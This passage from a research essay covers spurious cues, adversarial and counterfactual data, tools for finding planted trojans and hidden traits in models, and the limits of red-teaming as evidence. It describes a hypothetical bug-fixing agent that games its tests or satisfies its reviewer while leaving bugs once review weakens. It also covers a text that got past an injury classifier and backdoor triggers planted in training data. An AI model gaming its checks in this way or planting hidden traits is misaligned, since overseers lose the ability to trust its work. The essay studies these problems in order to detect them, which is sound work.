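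In the end, the third group's data were the most useful. A model trained on them made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts than one trained on the first group's data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Over the first four rounds, however, the data written without a model worked best.

Wallace and colleagues also measured two familiar artifacts. One was how well a classifier does when it reads only the second sentence. The other was how often the label is "entailed" when more than 90% of the second sentence's words appear in the passage. Both figures depend on how common each label is, which differed between the groups. The table therefore also shows how far each figure exceeds what the label frequencies alone would give. (These differences are approximate, because they assume that the examples used for each measurement had the same mix of labels as the whole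 dataset.)

| | No model | Unchanging model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the second sentence alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Gain over always answering "not entailed" (points) | 16.9 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Share "entailed" when most words are shared | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Excess over the overall share "entailed" (points) | 12.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

The link between shared words and entailment almost disappeared from the data written against the retrained model. After adjusting for label frequencies, the amount of information the second sentence alone gives about the label hardly changed. Shared words are a single cue that a writer can see and vary, but a classifier that sees only the second sentence can use any habit of phrasing, including ones nobody has listed. We would expect these results if human attacks mostly break visible cues.

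But the comparison is rough. With hundreds of sentences about each passage, the classifier could learn facts about the passages, such as the name of Michael Faraday's mother, and some of its accuracy may come from those facts. It is also unclear whether the workers noticed the overlap cue or broke it by accident.

Breaking the overlap cue in the new data did not make the three resulting models more resistant to it on HANS, where they did about as well as the model they started from. That model had already learned from several much larger datasets in which the cue was intact, and the workers wrote only about 7,000 verified examples in each group. As in the example with 1,000 training examples, there has to be enough new data to outweigh the old.

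### Changing the label and leaving the cue alone

A writer can also break the link between a hidden cue and the label by leaving the cue unchanged. In counterfactually augmented data, a person makes a small edit to an existing example that changes the right label. If a hidden cue survives the edit, it now appears with both labels. A cue that agreed with the label in 900 of the 1,000 original examples will agree in only 100 of the 1,000 edited copies, so its overall agreement falls to 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. The writer does not need to know about the cue or even see a model's answers.

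Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show when this works and when it backfires. In their linear model, the label y is +1 or −1. Each input has robust features, whose relation to the label holds everywhere, and spurious features, whose relation to it may change:

x_robust = y·μ_r + noise

x_spurious = y·μ_s + noise

Here μ_r and μ_s are the features' average values when y = +1. A least-squares model fitted to these data uses both kinds of feature, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

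A complete edit shifts the robust features by −2y·μ_r, so their average becomes that of the opposite label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. For an example with y = +1, the spurious features average μ_s in both the original and the edited copy, though the copy is labeled −1. Over the combined data, the spurious features are uncorrelated with the label and with the robust features, so least squares gives them zero weight.

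An incomplete edit changes only some of the robust features. Suppose a passage describes a woman with two children who are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. A writer can make the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking", or by changing "two" to "three". If every writer changes the verb, the number stays the same while the label changes. The model then cannot distinguish the number from a spurious cue and learns to ignore it.

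Joshi and He show that if the edited features carry a small enough part of the useful information, the model performs worse than one trained with no edits. So edits can remove hidden cues that a model shouldn't use, but may also remove evidence it needs.

To test this on real text, they sorted human edits of SNLI examples into six types and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. For comparison, they trained the same model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table gives accuracy (%) on test sets made with each type of edit.

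| Training data | Words replaced | Text inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.16 | 74.94 | 76.77 | 74.36 | 69.25 | 65.76 |
| Words replaced | 79.70 | 68.61 | 71.46 | 69.90 | 66.00 | 61.76 |
| Text inserted | 67.83 | 79.30 | 70.53 | 66.31 | 55.00 | 69.75 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.14 | 76.43 | 75.31 | 71.26 | 66.75 | 70.16 |

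Training on insertions gave 79.30% on other insertions but only 67.83% on word replacements, well below the 75.16% for training without edits. The loss was largest on negation, though that test set had only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with some of the others.

Variety seems to be the important factor. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI improved. The harm also largely disappeared when edits made up only 10% of a set of 7,000 examples. A model trained on that set with insertions scored 80.39% on word replacements, compared with 79.90% for a model trained without edits. The ordinary examples evidently kept the model using the features that the edits did not change.

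### Edits that move other cues

The linear model assumes that the editor leaves the spurious features unchanged, but people editing sentences change them too. Joshi and He found that when they included the edited examples, sentences with negation words were even more likely to be contradictions, and sentences that shared most of their words with the first sentence were even more likely to be entailed.

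Models trained on the edited data relied more on negation. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, their accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. In another test, which adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

Negation became more predictive even though it is a highly visible cue, because the editors were trying to change the label and adding "not" was a convenient way to do so. Hidden cues such as sentence length could shift in the same way whenever one kind of edit usually adds words. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) raises this problem for reward models, which score the answers of other models. Its remedy is to add pairs of answers that differ in irrelevant ways and label them as ties.

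Gardner and colleagues worked out what edits must do to remove the links between single words and labels. Suppose 56% of the reviews that contain "amazing" are positive. If editors leave the word in place and always reverse the verdict, 44% of the edited reviews that contain it are positive. The edited reviews then have the opposite artifact, which cancels the original only if the two sets are used together. If editors reverse the verdict half the time, whichever words they change, 50% of the edited reviews that contain "amazing" are positive.

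Gardner and colleagues compared this prediction with two sets of edits. For a typical word, edits to yes-or-no questions changed the answer a little less than half the time, and almost all the single-word artifacts disappeared. Edits to film reviews always reversed the verdict, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. The researchers caution that their result assumes edits to different words are independent, which real editors cannot achieve.

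A change in the instructions could protect many cues at once. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) targets pairs of words already known to be artifacts. A language model rewrites the first sentence to change the label and leaves the second sentence, which contains the suspect words, unchanged.

The same should hold for everything else in the second sentence. For example, one second sentence says that the bamboo seller "is not taking money for any of her sticks". If an editor rewrites the first sentence to say that she is giving the sticks away, the second follows from it, and its length, negation and every other word now appear with the opposite label. Editing this way would break second-sentence cues that nobody had noticed. It could still change cues that depend on both sentences, such as shared words, and the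 rewritten first sentences might contain new artifacts.

### Dependence on the model under attack

Selection acts on the cues that a particular model uses, so the resulting examples may be unusually hard for that model and others like it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, trained a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. On the second and third rounds, most scored at about chance. RoBERTa-large, the type of model that writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance.

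A score below chance means that something in the examples points the model towards wrong answers. Selection should produce this effect if different copies of RoBERTa-large learn some of the same shortcuts, whether or not the writers knew what those shortcuts were. Phang and colleagues caution that they could check only two attacked models.

They found stronger evidence when a program selected the examples by removing those that a given model's internal features made easy to answer. They ranked 18 models by accuracy on the remaining examples, and almost every model ranked several places lower when the program had used that same model to make the selection.

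A different model may therefore rely on a hidden cue that the attacks did not select against. *CoBA* (2025) similarly warns that data written to counter one model's biases may not work for others. But the benefits sometimes carry over. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the examples their workers had written against RoBERTa, it scored 85.8% on the expert test, compared with 83.1% after training on examples written without a model. ALBERT and RoBERTa evidently share some of the weaknesses that the workers found.

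### When the cue stays predictive

New examples weaken a model's reliance on a cue only if the cue agrees with the right answer less often in them than in the model's existing data. Selecting examples that fool the model lowers this agreement, but writers' habits can keep it high. The third step is right when those habits outweigh the selection, which happens if the cue almost never varies in what people write, if most of the errors come from easier targets, or if people's edits change the cue along with the label.

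The third step could easily be wrong for sentence length. Writers vary length all the time without thinking about it, so a model that relied heavily on it would soon make mistakes that revealed the shortcut. The fine detail of whiskers is the opposite case, because almost every new photo of a cat would strengthen the link.

Weak links between words and labels fall in between. Suppose a word agrees with the label in 56% of attempts, and the model errs on 20% of those attempts and 22% of the others. The word still agrees with the label in about 54% of the errors, so selection weakens the link, but very slowly. One such link does little harm, but a model may use thousands of them.

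Wallace and colleagues could see the overlap cue fade only because McCoy and colleagues had already identified it. The same data might have weakened or strengthened the link between the label and a cue that nobody has identified, and a falling rate of successful attacks would not show which had happened.

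## Tools and automated searches that go beyond what people notice

People may not need to notice a cue if software can point it out to them, or can disrupt it without anyone knowing what it is. Researchers have tried both approaches, often testing their tools on shortcuts they planted themselves, so they know what there is to find.

### Explaining a faulty model to its users

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation tools reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They altered hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs so that the training images in one class carried a planted cue (a hospital's text tag, stripes or a blurred background). In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty, although it has no bearing on bone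 age.

To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class, j. They then added the cue and counted how many images moved into that class:

spurious score = P( model answers j with the cue added | model did not answer j without it )

Models that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty. Those that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

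They tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods draw a heat map of the pixels that most affected an answer. TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user names. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

For the heat maps, they calculated three scores, each comparing two maps on a standard index of visual similarity. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods when the cue was the tag.

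| Score | Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | Faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | Faulty and normal models' maps of a tagged image | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |

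When the tag was in the image, the faulty model's heat maps usually highlighted it. But the normal model's maps looked moderately similar, so a user might wrongly conclude that the normal model also relied on the tag.

On untagged images, three of the four methods gave maps that differed clearly between the two models. This difference is of limited use, because a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, and a user would rarely have an unflawed copy of the model for comparison. The blur was even harder to detect than the tag. The heat maps did not reliably reveal it even when it was present, and TCAV struggled with it even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

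Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
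|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, each kind of explanation made people more cautious, lowering the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. Only the warned participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Someone has to suspect a cue before they can test for it with TCAV.

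Even a tool that shows people a cue may not help if they cannot make sense of the cue. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw which words a model used to detect deceptive reviews. When they could not work out why a word mattered, they ignored it or made up an explanation that did not match the model's behaviour. Descriptions written by a language model helped them rely on the detection model more selectively, though they tended to accept the descriptions that fitted their own rules of thumb.

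Explanations can also give people unjustified confidence in a model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations with added material that might persuade people that a biased model was fair. Participants predicted whether candidates would pass the bar exam, and, as the title indicates, the added material increased support for a discriminatory model.

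### Making images that trigger the shortcut

A heat map is most useful when someone already has an image that contains the cue, but feature synthesis does not need one. It builds images that push a model towards a chosen answer, so anything recognisable in them is a candidate cue.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on 12 trojans, which are deliberately planted shortcuts. They added the trojans to a ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling a small share of its ImageNet training photos. Four trojans respond to a patch, such as a smiley emoji that makes the model label the photo "bullfrog". Four respond to a style, such as a photo repainted to look like jellybeans. The other four respond to an ordinary object in the photo, such as a fork that makes the model label it "cicada". The patches and styles worked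 on 82 to 100% of test photos, and the objects on 31 to 43%.

They first gave 16 attribution tools photos that contained a patch and checked whether the tools' heat maps marked the patch's position. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the answer changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

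They then tested nine synthesis methods. The methods were given the wrong answer that each trojan produces, but no images of its trigger. For each method, 100 people used its images to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. This combination gave the best results, but not by a statistically significant margin. No single method helped people identify the triggers more than half the time, and none worked when the trigger was a style.

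Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that with the best method, people picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, only about 42% recognised it. People also had a lot of help, since one of the options was always right and the triggers were familiar things. Casper and colleagues add that planted shortcuts tend to be unusually strong, so real ones may be harder to find.

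The competition produced better results, with one entry setting a new record on the multiple-choice test. Entrants also tried to name four secret object triggers without being given options. Two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these, TextCAVs, started with a list of concepts suggested by a language model and looked for those that affected the trojaned model more than a clean one. That comparison would not be available for most natural shortcuts, because other models trained on the same data may have learned them too.

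Styles remained elusive. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may represent styles badly, or that crowd workers may be unable to recognise them.

### Recognisable pictures and hidden patterns

Some methods redraw a trigger to make it easier to recognise. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one called FEUD. A program estimates the trigger, another model describes the estimate in words, and an image generator redraws it using the description. This should work well when the trigger is a familiar object. But if a model relied on something like the faint checkerboard in the cat photos, the image generator might turn that pattern into a familiar object that the model does not use.

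A picture can mislead even without redrawing. Casper and colleagues warn that a synthetic patch may look meaningful to people but affect the model through a hidden pattern. Partly for this reason, they developed SNAFUE, which replaces synthetic patches with pieces of real photos. It works as follows:

1. It makes synthetic patches that push the model towards a chosen wrong answer.
2. It searches about 265,000 natural images for the 300 that the model represents most similarly to those patches.
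3. It pastes each of the 300 into other photos and keeps the ten that do most to make the model give the wrong answer.

SNAFUE also finds shortcuts that nobody planted. Adding a cat to a photo of an envelope can make a classifier answer "carton", and adding a young child to a photo of a tandem bicycle can make it answer "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the dataset. Ten different cats having the same effect is good evidence that the visible cat causes the error, though it might not, because natural images can also contain hidden patterns.

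Someone has to look at the ten images and say what they have in common. When the researchers gave this job to a captioning model and ChatGPT, the programs succeeded with cats and children. They found no common theme in a set of images with parallel lines, and missed some of the important qualities in a set of red and orange cars.

### Helping writers to change the right words

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave human adversaries tools for a deliberately simple text task. A language model continues a story by one sentence, and a classifier blocks any continuation that introduces an injury. The adversaries, paid contractors, had to write something that introduced an injury but that the classifier would score as safe.

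The tools highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score. When a writer clicked on a word, the tools listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The table shows the average number of minutes per success, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
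| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tools cut the time by more than a third in both cases. They help writers most with varying a cue, but they also partly remove the need to suspect it. A writer who would never suspect the word "to" might still see a useful replacement for it near the top of the list, and could use it without knowing why it works. By repeating this over many words, a writer could even exploit a cue made up of many weak ones.

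Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to fool the classifier, with or without the tools. But it did not reduce the classifier's mistakes on ordinary story continuations. In a sample of about 100,000 snippets, 2,447 were injurious, and the classifier missed two of them before the training and two after. With so few misses, the test could hardly have shown an improvement.

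In a later, more critical review, Redwood Research, which ran the project, reported that random failures had not become rarer and that egregious ones remained. One of the researchers had used the tools to write, in about 40 minutes, a continuation that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone's throat had been slit the day before. Their instructions encouraged this by asking them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. Borderline cases are easier to find but are weaker evidence of whether a model will catch obvious injuries. People are also more likely to disagree about how to label them, although other people confirmed 84% of the tool-assisted examples in the final test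 set.

Redwood Research suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples. If so, the adversarial data introduced a new spurious cue. The classifier may also have been too small to learn the task well. Even after training on thousands of tool-assisted examples, it rated over 99% of similar new ones as less than 50% likely to be injurious. Many of its failures may therefore reflect limited ability rather than a shortcut.

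### Searching without a person

Adversarial training on images usually involves no human writers. For each training image, a program searches for the small perturbation that does most to increase the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered image with its original label. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is the image, y its label, δ the perturbation and ε the limit on its size.

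The label y stays the same however the program alters the image. Nobody checks the altered images, so a rule has to guarantee that the label is still right. The usual rule limits the change in any pixel to ε, for example 8 brightness levels out of 255, on the assumption that such a small change cannot turn a cat into a dog. Without a limit, the program could replace the cat with a dog, and training would teach the model to call the dog a cat.

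In the earlier example of one strong cue and a thousand faint pixels, this works well even if nobody knows that the faint pixels predict anything. A perturbation of 0.1 barely weakens the strong cue, but it makes the faint pixels point to the wrong class. Any weight on the faint pixels now hurts the classifier, so it does best to ignore them. Ordinary accuracy falls from 99.5% to 97.7%, while accuracy under attack rises from about 69% to 97.1%.

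But adversarial training barely changes how much the classifier relies on the strong cue, even if that cue is a hospital tag. If the faint pixels were the real evidence and the tag was spurious, the training would make the classifier depend entirely on the tag.

The rule can also be wrong. A hairline fracture might appear on an X-ray as a line only a few brightness levels darker than the surrounding bone. A perturbation within the limit could erase the line, and the model would then learn to report a fracture in an image that no longer shows one.

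It is harder to find a rule that works for text, because a change as small as adding "not" can reverse the right answer. Ziegler and colleagues note that most automated attacks on language models either make small changes that supposedly preserve the label or use tasks where a program can check the answer. The rules of Go provide such a check, so a program could discover the ring attack without anyone judging its games. The templates in HANS similarly fix the right answer in advance. Neither approach could settle whether a story implies an injury, so people had to judge the examples.

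### Using a language model to suspect and test cues

*UNMASK* describes a pipeline that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers without human help:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any input.
2. The pipeline removes duplicates, and language models check and repair the code.
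3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
4. The pipeline checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
5. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer, and a different language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the label reliably falls, the pipeline concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

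On MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the second step. The pipeline then selected the ten that did best in the statistical tests and confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change in the label's probability after the edit (points) | Confirmed for |
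|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence has over 1.5 times as many words as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The second sentence has a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

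The last pattern predicts its label best but failed the final test. *UNMASK* presents this as evidence that a model need not use a strong link in the data. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. The average change of 7.4 points is larger than for two patterns that the pipeline confirmed for BERT. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to reach statistical significance.

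Retraining BERT with the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points, to 64.99%, where chance is 50%. So the pipeline can find a real shortcut and make a model less dependent on it, although most of the problem remained.

All ten patterns were variations on shared words, negation and other absolute words, or length. People had already reported cues of these kinds, and the language model's training data may have included those reports. The experiment therefore shows that software can propose familiar cues in place of people, but not that it can find cues people would never think of.

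The results on other data are somewhat more encouraging. In online comments labelled for toxicity, the pipeline found that classifiers relied on frequent use of "you", which is not on the dataset's list of sensitive attributes. In data on which chatbot answers people prefer, it found that preference was linked to answer length, the number of list items and similar features. Counting individual words would miss most of these. However, the researchers did not test whether any model uses these links to preference.

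The pipeline cannot always distinguish spurious cues from genuine ones. For the toxic comments, the confirmed pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which surely help to make a comment toxic. In film reviews, the pipeline confirmed none of the 13 patterns it tested, all of them words such as "worst" and "brilliant". This was the right result, since those words express the verdict, but it may have followed from how the reviews were edited. The edits had to preserve the verdict, so they presumably replaced one negative word with another, which would not be expected to change the classifier's output.

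The automated judging was fairly reliable. In a check of 100 accepted edits to sentence pairs, 94 had kept the right label. But an edit that removes one pattern may change something else, and the pipeline often removes several patterns at once. The measured change is therefore an upper bound on the effect of any one pattern.

The main limitation is that every candidate must be a rule that can be written as code, which is hard to do for topic and style. A rule could in principle add up the small weights of thousands of words, but a language model is unlikely to propose such a rule after reading batches of examples. The z-scores of Gardner and colleagues are better suited to finding these small word-level cues, because they test every word without anyone having to suggest it.

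### Finding a trait that someone has hidden in data

Subliminal learning requires a different kind of search because the student model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Two recent methods are designed to recover the trait when it isn't known in advance.

Egan and colleagues compare several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks. They train a copy of one base model on each dataset and record how its parameters change. The trait should push every copy in nearly the same direction by nearly the same amount, while useful skills should vary with the task. To isolate the trait, they multiply the average change, Δ̄, by the inverse of a matrix S that records how much the changes vary between datasets:

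trait direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Suppose four datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 along the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. But the variances are 0.01 and 4. Since the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, applying S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance, which gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill.

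The result is a direction in a space with millions of dimensions or more, which nobody can read. Egan and colleagues therefore change the model by a large amount along this direction and look at what it writes. The model began to mention the hidden animal even when asked about unrelated things, such as the capital of France. A person can recognise these mentions, but they do not on their own show whether the model's preference is for or against the animal. A smaller adjustment removed the preference without harming the model's performance on its task.

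The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the output. It also needs several datasets from one teacher, and the researchers have tested it on only one base model. They did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions, which an adversary would have the most trouble triggering.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* works from a single dataset and gives its answer in words. It looks for the system prompt that would make an ordinary copy of the model most likely to write the data. When the teacher's trait came from a prompt s*, the average loss under another prompt s is

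H(s*) + KL(s* ‖ s)

where H is again the entropy and KL the divergence, here between the answers under the two prompts. The loss is lowest when s is the teacher's own prompt, so in principle the data reveal it.

There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE first finds a set of numbers that works well in place of a prompt. It then asks the model to put these numbers into words, and builds up a text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. With number lists from teacher models that favored one of four animals, 18 of SALVE's 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. A closely related method got 17 right, and seven other text-search methods got none. SALVE sometimes recovered a trait even when a student model trained on the data did not pick it up.

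A search can fit the data well without producing anything a person can use. The average loss was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt and 0.437 with SALVE's. One of the seven failed methods reached 0.452, almost as good as SALVE, but its prompts were gibberish. The method had picked up some of the signal in the data, but nobody reading its prompts would have guessed that the teacher loved cats.

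### What the methods leave to people

The table sorts the methods that look for cues in a model's input by the four abilities an adversary needs.

| Method | Detect | Suspect | Vary | Judge | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | If the cue is in the image | Partly | No | No | Recognise what the map highlights |
| TCAV | If the user names the cue | No | No | No | Think of the cue and name it |
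| Feature synthesis | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Recognise and name what the images have in common |
| Word highlights and replacements | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Judge whether the label still holds |
| Training on small perturbations | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | By a size limit | Choose a limit that preserves the label |
| *UNMASK* | Yes | Yes, if a rule can express the cue | Yes | Mostly | Decide whether the cue is spurious |

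Of these methods, only training on small perturbations can deal with a cue that nobody ever identifies. It works because the perturbations are kept too small to change the right answer, but this also limits it to cues that a small change can reverse. The other methods can handle larger cues, but they need a person or a language model to propose the cue, recognise it or judge an altered input.

All of these methods can therefore miss a cue that is too strong for a small change to reverse, too unfamiliar to recognise in a picture and too complicated to write as a short rule. Some of the traces a scanner leaves across an X-ray may be like this. Badgeley and colleagues could test for them only because the hospital had recorded which scanner took each image and the researchers had thought to check.

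## What a failed search for counterexamples says about a proxy goal

A system can survive every attack people make on it and still pursue a proxy goal. We may still learn something from the attacks, but how much depends on which goals they could have exposed.

### Ruling out goals

An input can rule out a proxy goal only if the proxy and the intended goal would lead to different behaviour on it. Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agent had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, which a harder level with the coin still on the right would not have shown.

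Suppose a company trains an agent to fix software bugs. Every training task comes with automated tests, and an experienced engineer reads every fix. Three goals would have earned the agent the same reward: fixing the bug, making the tests pass, and satisfying the engineer. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has the first goal, 30% the second and 20% the third. It then gives the agent tasks where the tests miss the bug, and the agent fixes the bug every time.

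| Candidate goal | Weight before | What an agent with this goal does when the tests miss the bug | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug (intended) | 50% | Fixes it | 71% |
| Make the automated tests pass (visible proxy) | 30% | Leaves it | 0% |
| Satisfy the engineer (hidden proxy) | 20% | Fixes it, because the engineer would notice | 29% |

The two surviving goals had a combined weight of 70%, so the intended goal now has 50/70, or about 71%, and the hidden proxy has 20/70, or about 29%. The company has good reason to be more confident in the agent, but the intended goal is still only 2.5 times as likely as the hidden proxy, the same as before the test. Passing more tasks of this kind cannot raise the intended goal's weight above about 71%.

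This hidden proxy is hard to expose because a counterexample needs an answer that people can judge. When people can judge the agent's work well, trying to satisfy them usually leads to the same behavior as trying to do the work properly. The company could tell the two goals apart by having a novice review the fixes and an expert check them later without the agent's knowledge, but only if someone already suspected the proxy.

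The result also depends heavily on the starting weights. If the company had begun with 65% on the intended goal and 5% on the hidden proxy, the same test would have left the intended goal at 93%. The agent would have behaved identically in the test, so its behaviour cannot show which starting weights were better. The calculation also leaves out any goals that nobody listed.

### Right answers and needless searches

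People who look only for wrong answers can miss a proxy even on inputs that expose it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the agent could search the web or run Python code. One of the irrelevant cues was a made-up label naming a web index as the question's source. During training, the label appeared on every factual question and no maths problems.

The researchers then tested the agent on school-level maths problems, where searching does not help. It searched on 0.9% of them without the label and 40.1% with it. Its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.4% to 83.0%, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. An adversary paid for wrong answers would have had little reason to keep these inputs. Some of the other cues reduced accuracy more. The formatting instruction, for example, lowered it from 93.4% to 81.6% on the same problems.

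The agent's habit of searching needlessly is a shortcut in one decision, and the agent may still have been trying to solve the problem. But the habit is a useful model of how a proxy goal could go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues found it because they had planted the cue, a source label, and recorded each search. Someone writing increasingly hard maths problems would have had no reason to add such a label.

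### What 3,000 failed attempts can show

Suppose people try 3,000 times to make a system fail, and never succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of causing a failure, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

Suppose a search tests 3,000 independently drawn inputs and finds no failures. If the failure rate were about 0.1%, the chance of this result would be about 5%. So we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as those tested.

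Even for such inputs, a rate just under 0.1% would allow nearly 1,000 failures in a million uses. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, calculates the risk over a whole period of use. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, and the system then behaves acceptably n times in a row, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

m / (m + n + 1)

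After 3,000 successes, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 30 uses and 50% over the next 3,000. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, since we might expect failures to be rare to begin with. The risk is also much lower if serious harm takes more than one failure, because the chance of two or more failures in the next 30 uses is roughly the square of 1%, or 0.01%. That estimate may be too low for a proxy goal, because a change in circumstances that exposes the proxy once is likely to expose it repeatedly.

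Such a change also makes the attempts a poor guide to later use. Suppose the bug-fixing company replaces its engineers, who missed only one mistake in a million, with an automated reviewer that misses one in ten. If each of the 3,000 attempts gave the agent one chance to leave a mistake, the chance that the engineers would have missed even one is about 0.3%. An agent whose only goal is to satisfy its reviewer would therefore almost certainly have passed every attempt, yet it could leave about one mistake in ten once the automated reviewer takes over. The statistical bound was correct for work that engineers reviewed, but it doesn't apply to work that the automated reviewer checks.

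Adaptive attacks also violate the assumption of independence. A human adversary looks at the last answer before writing the next input, and often tries many versions of the same idea. If 30 people each write 100 versions of one idea, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the company has 30 independent results instead of 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate for such ideas is then about 9.5%.

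Retraining between rounds causes another problem, because attempts against an earlier version of the system are not direct evidence about the latest one. Suppose researchers keep running rounds of 3,000 attempts until one round finds no failures. If retraining fixes only the particular inputs that failed, and the true failure rate stays at 0.1%, each round has a 5% chance of finding nothing. The chance of at least one such round within 14 rounds is about 51%. The researchers would then report a clean result, although the system had not improved.

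A skilled adversary who concentrates on likely weaknesses should find many failures that random inputs would miss. A failed attack can therefore be strong evidence about cues within that adversary's reach, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. A more natural way to report such a search is the time needed per success, which Ziegler and colleagues measured for their injury classifier, though this too applies only to adversaries with similar skills and tools.

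### Accidental proxies and deliberate concealment

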